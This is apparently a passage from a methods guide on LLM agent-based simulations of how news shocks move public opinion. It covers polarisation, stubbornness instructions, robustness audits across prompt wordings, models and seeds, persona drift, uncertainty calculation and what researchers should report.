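Agents polarise when they move further apart, not when they merely stay apart. All five of Yang's main models either moved towards a hostile neighbour or did not move. Dhayalkar found that between 5% and 24% of updates moved away from the other agent, depending on the model. Some of these were probably drift, since an agent whose confidence rises whatever it hears will move away from any neighbour with lower confidence. But *Redundancy Is Not Independence* cites a 2026 study in *Nature Communications* in which networked agents polarised, so whether agents polarise may depend on the model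 and the set-up.

### Remedies

*Redundancy Is Not Independence* tested three ways to slow the loss of variety. The first gave each agent a private opinion and told it to rely on that opinion in public. The second made each agent reason from its occupation. The third, which was the most effective, removed names, merged near-identical arguments and brought back arguments from a side that had almost disappeared. It also accepted a change of opinion only if the agent moved in the same direction when it read the arguments in the opposite order.

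That last method doubled the average final variance, from 0.113 to 0.226, and no population ended in complete agreement. But the variance still halved within ten rounds in 91 of 108 runs, on average about one round later than without the method. The method also makes opinions harder to change by design, so the greater variance doesn't show that the agents were reasoning more like people.

Many researchers tell agents to be stubborn. Chuang and colleagues told some agents to believe only information that supported their views. When these agents discussed true statements, the standard deviation rose from 1.49 to 1.52. In Yang's tests, ordinary agents closed about half the gap between two opposing communities, while agents with a confirmation-bias instruction left it almost unchanged. A milder instruction may not prevent convergence. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, 13 of the 25 agents had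 one, and most groups still converged.

A researcher who tells agents to ignore opposing views can't present lasting division as a finding. The instruction also changes how agents react to the news, because a stubborn agent will dismiss a report that contradicts its views as readily as a neighbour's post. A simulation could therefore match the real spread of opinion but underestimate the effect of the news.

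Assuming that agents are stubborn is legitimate if the researcher sets the strength of that stubbornness from human data. The Friedkin–Johnsen formula represents stubbornness as a number that the researcher can estimate and vary. An instruction telling agents to be stubborn needs similar calibration. If 70% of readers in a pilot kept their opinions, the researcher can try several wordings until about 70% of agents do too. Because the researcher fitted that share, it isn't evidence for the simulation, which must be tested on something the pilot did not determine, such as how opinion changes over the following two weeks.

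Running the agents on several models would stop a single model's opinion from dominating. None of the experiments described here tests this directly. Yang's results suggest that it would help more on some topics than on others, since three of the four models in the table pulled opinion in the same direction on vaccines. Mixing models can also create artificial disagreement. If one model plays most of the conservatives and another most of the liberals, a difference between the models will look like a difference between the parties. Assigning models to personas at random avoids this, and the researcher can then check whether opinions divide by model.

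Selective exposure, in which agents mostly see posts from like-minded agents, is easier to justify than stubbornness because researchers can often measure it from whom real people follow. In the 2026 ship debate, it slowed the Llama agents' drift and preserved much of the original division when separation was nearly complete. But it can't remove the pull that solo agents show, since they read no posts. A researcher who sets the amount of separation by hand faces the same objection as one who sets stubbornness by hand, and should show how the result changes when the camps have more contact.

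## Testing whether the result is stable

A simulation can pass all the earlier tests and still produce a result that depends on one prompt or one model. To check for this, the researcher changes something that shouldn't affect the conclusion, repeats the simulation, and sees whether the conclusion holds.

| Stability across | What the researcher changes |
|---|---|
| Repeated runs | The random seed, including which personas it draws |
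| Prompt wordings | Phrasing and layout, with the same content |
| Models | The developer, size or version |
| Population sizes | The number of agents |
| Lengths of run | The number of steps |

A result can be stable in one of these ways and unstable in another. Each test should compare the effect of the news, measured against a matched control run. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) does this by checking whether the effect of an intervention holds across models and wordings. The effect can persist even when average opinion shifts between set-ups. When *The PIMMUR Principles* reworded the prompts of the fake-news simulation from the opening section, the agents became more sceptical overall, but removing the confirmation-bias instruction still lowered the share of believers, by 16 percentage points compared with 23 under the original wording.

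### Getting the same answer twice

*Temperature* controls how randomly a model picks each word. At temperature 0 it always picks the most likely one. The *random seed* fixes the program's other chance events, such as which agents meet. With temperature 0 and a fixed seed, a simulation should produce the same result every time, but results can still vary when the model runs on a provider's servers, because the provider may batch, route or cache requests differently from day to day. In *ODD+LLM*, Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026) ask researchers to report such sources of variation.

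Identical results across runs show only that the researcher repeated the same simulation. Suppose each of 100 agents has a 51% chance of answering "against" and a 49% chance of answering "for". At temperature 0, all 100 answer "against" in every run. If a small change in the prompt reverses the two percentages, all 100 answer "for". With normal randomness, the same change would shift the expected count by only about two agents. Temperature 0 can therefore create unanimity and exaggerate the effect of wording, and the zero spread between runs can be mistaken for precision.

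### One persona in three layouts

*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, May 2026) showed how much the layout of a persona alone can affect agents' behavior. Two agents played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if both betray. Every persona described a strategic player who wants the highest payoff, but some agents received this description as a paragraph, some as a bullet list and some as a table. With GPT-5.2, agents with the bullet list cooperated 76 percentage points less often than agents with the paragraph.

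A follow-up from October, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* by Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), gives fuller figures. Cooperation fell from 98% with the paragraph to 23% with the list. The table shows the largest gap in cooperation, in percentage points, between any two versions of each prompt component.

| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
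|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout of the persona | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Wording of the rules | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0 | 8.8 |
| Layout of the game's history | 6.2 | 2.7 | 13.8 | 1.0 |

A researcher who had tested only DeepSeek would have concluded that layout hardly matters. In the other models, part of the effect could come from unreadable answers. The program recorded a betrayal if it couldn't read an agent's answer after one retry, so a layout that produced more unreadable answers would lower recorded cooperation even if the agents' choices stayed the same. The program logged these failures, so comparing their rates across conditions would show whether some layouts produced more of them.

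Testing agents one at a time can underestimate how much wording affects them. When GPT-5.2 played against fixed strategies, such as always cooperating, the switch from paragraph to list changed its cooperation by 27 points on average. Against another GPT-5.2 agent, the change was 75 points, probably because each agent reacts to the other's betrayals. Interaction also increased the effect for Claude and Gemini, but reduced it by about 9 points for DeepSeek. Neighbours' posts could similarly alter the effect of wording in a news-shock simulation, so the researcher should test wordings on the connected population.

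Ye and colleagues' other simulation is closer to a news feed. For 15 rounds, 100 agents with fixed opinions on regulating AI could post, repost and reply. When the researchers rewrote the personas given to GPT-5.2 from bullets into prose, the agents chose the same type of action 99.7% of the time, but they chose the same agent to reply to or repost only 55% of the time. Agents with prose personas engaged more with agents from other opinion camps. A count of posts and replies would have shown almost no difference, even though news would have crossed between the camps more easily.

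The May paper varied eight choices across both simulations with GPT-5.2, and by a rough count two of them changed the basic conclusion. Persona layout determined whether agents mostly cooperated. Giving agents slightly more like-minded neighbours at the start raised the share of interactions within a camp from 46% to 54%, which turned a mixed network into something like an echo chamber. Three choices changed the size of a result: the wording of the rules, who held the best-connected positions, and the length of the feed. The layout of the history, the length of memory and how often agents were active had little or no effect.

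However, the two papers disagree about which choices are harmless. In the May paper, a longer feed made GPT-5.2's agents interact more within their own camps, while their activity level made no detectable difference. In the October paper, activity level had a clear effect and feed length had none. The settings may have differed, but researchers evidently can't assume that a choice found harmless in someone else's audit will be harmless in their own simulation.

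Rewording a prompt can also reverse the direction of an effect. *Bias Cascade* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) simulated 30 classic social-science experiments and checked whether each treatment pushed the outcome the same way as it had among people. With the original role instruction, GLM-5.3 matched the human direction in an average of 19.8 experiments, reversed it in 6.2, and showed no effect in the rest. Of five paraphrases of that instruction, the best gave 22.2 matches and 4.4 reversals, while the worst gave 16.2 matches and reversed the direction in 9.6 experiments, almost a third of the total.

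### The proposed audit

Ye and colleagues argue that a claim should be no stronger than the robustness tests behind it. Exploring a hypothesis requires modest checks, explaining why something happens requires more, and advising on policy requires the most. Their audit has five steps, adapted here to a news shock:

1. State the claim, such as "this report lowers average support for at least a week".
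2. List the choices that could affect the claim, and mark which ones represent something in society.
3. Before seeing any results, fix the alternative versions, the models, the number of runs and what would count as the claim surviving.
4. Report how much each change moved the result, with its uncertainty.
5. Classify the claim as robust, limited in scope, dependent on the implementation, or inconclusive.

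The second step determines how to interpret the rest. A result that depends on the number of like-minded neighbours may still be a sound finding about certain kinds of communities, because that number represents something real. But bullet points in a persona represent nothing outside the program, so we can learn little about people from a result that depends on them.

Auditing every choice would take too many resources, so Ye and colleagues recommend starting with the choices most likely to undermine the claim and listing the ones left untested. They don't claim to have fully audited their own simulations.

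### Rerunning a simulation on a newer model

Repeating a published simulation with a newer model tests both the model and the written description. Downes and colleagues repeated the naming game by Ashery and colleagues, in which agents must agree on a shared word. They used 24 agents, which chose between the letters M and Q, and ran them on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the original did not use. In their closest reconstruction, the agents settled on M in 7 of 20 runs. In six other versions, which changed details such as the format of the agents' memory, they settled on M in 6 to 11 runs, which is within chance.

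The original prompt asks the model to answer as an outside observer predicting a player's choice. Downes and colleagues also tried telling the model that it was the player, which is the natural way to write such a prompt. With this change, all 20 runs settled on M, about three times as fast. Anyone who overlooked the observer phrasing in the original paper would have reported a universal preference for M. The model and its settings also differed from the original's, so the experiment doesn't show that the original model would have reacted the same way.

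Newer and larger models often reproduce human experiments better. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters failed to replicate six of nine laboratory experiments, while the 72-billion version replicated seven. But when agents interact, changing the model can change the whole pattern of results. Kuroki and colleagues swapped the model behind EconAgent, a simulated economy, and found that the economic indicators moved under every model, but in different ways.

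Even upgrading to a newer model in the same family can reverse the conclusion. In the electric-car study by Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues, the standard deviation of opinion after 20 rounds of discussion was 0.08 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.36 with Claude Sonnet 5. In OpenAI's family, the newer model produced more agreement, with a standard deviation of 0.34 for GPT-4.1 and 0.12 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

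### Drift that depends on the model

Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues also measured *alignment drift*, the loss of an agent's assigned opinion during discussion. They gave five agents strong personas in favour of the subsidies and five strong personas against, such as a climate scientist and the head of a taxpayers' union. They then calculated how far the agents had moved on average:

$$D=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|x_i(T)-x_i(0)|$$

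Here $x_i(0)$ and $x_i(T)$ are agent $i$'s first and last attitude scores, and $n$ is the number of agents. The last column of the table gives the share of agents that were still on their original side after discussion.

| Model | Movement with discussion | Movement without | Still on the same side |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.17 | 0.11 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 97% |
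| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.33 | 0.16 | 90% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.51 | 0.26 | 60% |

Without discussion, every agent in all five models stayed on its side, so the agents that left their side did so because of discussion. Discussion increased the average movement of the Opus agents by 0.25 but did not increase that of the GPT-4.1 agents. 40% of the Opus agents left their side. About half of these crossed to the other side, and the rest presumably ended at exactly zero.

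If a news report arrives in round 15 of such a simulation, the GPT-4.1 agents are in two firm camps by then, while the Opus agents are much more moderate. Any difference in how the two groups react could then come entirely from what happened before the report. The researcher should therefore survey the agents just before the news and compare their opinions with the ones they were assigned.

The differences between models seem fairly general. On a second issue, the four-day working week, the six models tested ranked in nearly the same order by how much disagreement remained (rank correlation 0.83). Doubling the agents to 20 and the rounds to 40 preserved the overall patterns in the five models rerun. Each condition had only three to five runs, though, and both issues concern economic policy.

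### Adding agents

A larger population doesn't automatically give a steadier result, since the errors of ES-MAS varied erratically with population size. Zheng, Yao and colleagues increased the number of agents in their 30 experiments by half and then doubled it, and neither change had a significant effect. They score a model by its share of matches minus its share of reversals. Their test was not very sensitive, because doubling the population could have changed the score of 0.45 by anything from −0.12 to +0.27.

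*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) replaces the agents in eight published simulations with an equation that takes much less computation. When agents respond only to their neighbours or their own community, the equation's error persists in large populations and may grow. Most news-shock simulations limit what agents see in this way, so a researcher can't assume that a simple formula fitted to 50 agents will describe 5,000.

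A fair comparison of population sizes holds constant the number of neighbours per agent and the share of agents who receive the news. Otherwise, the agents' exposure to the news changes along with population size.

### Personas over a long run

Pohl and colleagues warned that errors in agents' opinions may accumulate over repeated rounds. An agent's persona can also fade. In *Stable Personas* (2026), Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues had seven models play people with strong, moderate or few signs of attention deficit disorder in conversations of 18 turns. After turns 6, 12 and 18, each agent completed a symptom questionnaire, and three of the seven models rated its behaviour from the conversation. Both scores ran from 0 to 36.

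Between turns 6 and 18, the agents with strong symptoms hardly changed their own answers (+0.2), but the ratings of their behaviour fell by 3.5 points. The drop was 5.5 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.6 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The conversation partner was neutral and never argued, so a heated debate might weaken personas faster. In a news-shock simulation, the same fading could make the posts that neighbours read blander while leaving survey answers intact.

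Earlier work found faster drift. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which models departed from their instructions within eight rounds, possibly because the instructions receive less attention as the conversation gets longer. That study used LLaMA-2-70B, which is now very old. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites another 2024 study in which encouraging agents to debate made their personas less stable.

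*SPASM* (2026) offers a way to track persona fading without affecting the run. Before each turn, the program makes a separate call to the model with the same persona and history, plus fixed questions about the persona. It compares the answers with those from the start and keeps them out of the conversation. The separate call should also include a request for a short post, because an agent's self-description can stay stable while the persona fades from its behaviour.

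Fine-tuning can also help. *Point of Order* (2025) measured how accurately simulated turns could be matched to the right speaker early and late in long civic meetings. Accuracy changed by an average of 0.128 for prompt-only agents and 0.080 for fine-tuned ones.

A simple way to test whether run length affects the result is to deliver the same report on day 0 in one set of runs and on day 20 in another, each with its own control runs. If the later report has a much smaller effect, the agents have probably changed by then.

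Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues also found that prompt wording explained less than 1% of the variation in scores. This doesn't necessarily contradict the Prisoner's Dilemma results, because the personas in their study ranged from almost no symptoms to severe ones, and nearly any other influence would look small beside that range. Agents with moderate symptoms scored themselves at 15.1 when the prompt listed their traits as numbers and at 21.1 when it described them in words. Agents with strong symptoms scored themselves at 30.1 with numbers and 28.2 with words, so the two differences partly cancelled out. A news effect is usually much smaller than the gap between personas, and a wording effect of this size could easily hide it.

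### A small audit

Suppose a researcher tests a news shock with every combination of three models, four prompt wordings and five seeds, which makes 60 pairs of news and control runs. In the invented results below, each number is the average effect over the five seeds.

| Model | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.20 | −0.19 | −0.13 | −0.12 | −0.16 |
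| B | −0.14 | −0.13 | −0.07 | −0.06 | −0.10 |
| C | −0.08 | −0.07 | −0.01 | 0.00 | −0.04 |

The overall average is −0.10, but a researcher who had tried only one combination could have reported anything from −0.20 to no effect. The standard deviation is 0.06 between models and about 0.04 between wordings. Suppose it is 0.02 between seeds. The standard error of the overall average is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.06^2}{3}+\frac{0.04^2}{4}+\frac{0.02^2}{60}}\approx 0.040$$

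With 50 seeds, the last denominator becomes 600 and the standard error is still about 0.040, so ten times as many runs barely reduce it. Doubling the number of models to six would lower the standard error to 0.032, and doubling the number of wordings to eight would lower it to 0.037.

With so few models and wordings, the multiplier for a 95% interval is about 3 instead of the usual 2. The effect is therefore −0.10 ± 0.12, and the researcher can't rule out an effect of zero. An estimate for these three models alone is more precise, because the first term drops out and the standard error falls to 0.020.

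The formula assumes that models, wordings and seeds vary independently and that their effects add up, so that a given wording shifts every model by the same amount. This was far from true in the Prisoner's Dilemma results, where one change of layout moved some models ten times as much as it moved another. When wording affects models differently, the formula needs another term for combinations of model and wording. The formula also assumes that each of the 60 pairs has its own random variation. If each seed draws a set of personas that all the models share, the last denominator is 5, and the standard error rises slightly to 0.041.

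Three models are a weak sample of all models because researchers choose them for price and convenience, and models trained on similar text may share the same errors. Three values also give a poor estimate of the spread. Even if the models were a random sample from a bell curve, an observed standard deviation of 0.06 would be compatible with a true one from 0.03 to 0.38. It is best to report each model's result next to the average.

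### When small differences should matter

Some variation between runs is realistic, because small differences in a real crowd can change what the whole crowd does. The sociologist Mark Granovetter gave an example in 1978, adapted here to a march. One of 100 people will march alone, a second will join once one person is marching, a third once two are, and so on, until everybody is marching. If the second person instead waits for two others, the march stops at one. A simulation would be right to give these two crowds opposite outcomes, even though they differ by only one person's threshold for joining.

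The researcher can tell this kind of sensitivity from instability by comparing the spread between seeds with the spread between comparable real events. Suppose the effects of eight similar protests on real opinion had a standard deviation of 0.05, while repeated runs of one simulated protest have a standard deviation of 0.12. The real protests should vary more than the repeated runs, because they took place in different towns and months and polling error added to their spread, but they vary less. With only eight events, the true spread could be as high as 0.10, but that is still below 0.12, so the simulation is probably unstable.

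The distribution of outcomes across runs should also match the real one. If real protests either fizzle out or grow very large, the simulated ones should do the same, in roughly similar proportions. If every run ended in a medium-sized protest, the simulation would be too stable.

This defence covers only differences that could exist between real events, such as who hears the news first. It doesn't cover variation caused by bullet points or a software update, which has no counterpart in real events.

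### What to record

Published papers rarely contain enough detail for these tests. Downes and colleagues reviewed 28 simulations, including *S³*, HiSim and the fake-news study. They found that readers would have to guess at least part of 77% of the details about building prompts and reading answers. On average, a paper left 25 choices undetermined, and *S³* left the most, with 40. For 93% of the simulations, the paper did not report how often answers were unreadable. One person did all the scoring, so the percentages are approximate.

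A report on a news-shock simulation should include the following.

| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Model version | Exact version, provider, dates of use, temperature and other settings, for the scoring model as well as the agents |
| Prompts | The complete text and layout, with one real example that includes an agent's memory |
| Seeds | Every seed and what it controls |
| Failed calls | Refusals and unreadable answers in each condition, the number of retries, and the value used in their place |
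| Event text | The exact wording of the news and the placebo, who received it, and at which step |
| All runs | Every run, including pilots and abandoned ones, with the model's raw output |

Researchers need to count failed calls separately for news runs and control runs. Suppose the true average attitude is −0.40 in both, and the program records every failed call as 0. If the model refuses 6% of calls in the news runs, where the news is violent, and 1% in the control runs, the recorded averages are −0.376 and −0.396. The refusals alone would produce an apparent effect of +0.02.

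Raw output matters most once the provider withdraws the model. Nobody can then repeat the runs, but other researchers can still rescore the saved posts and check the published effect.
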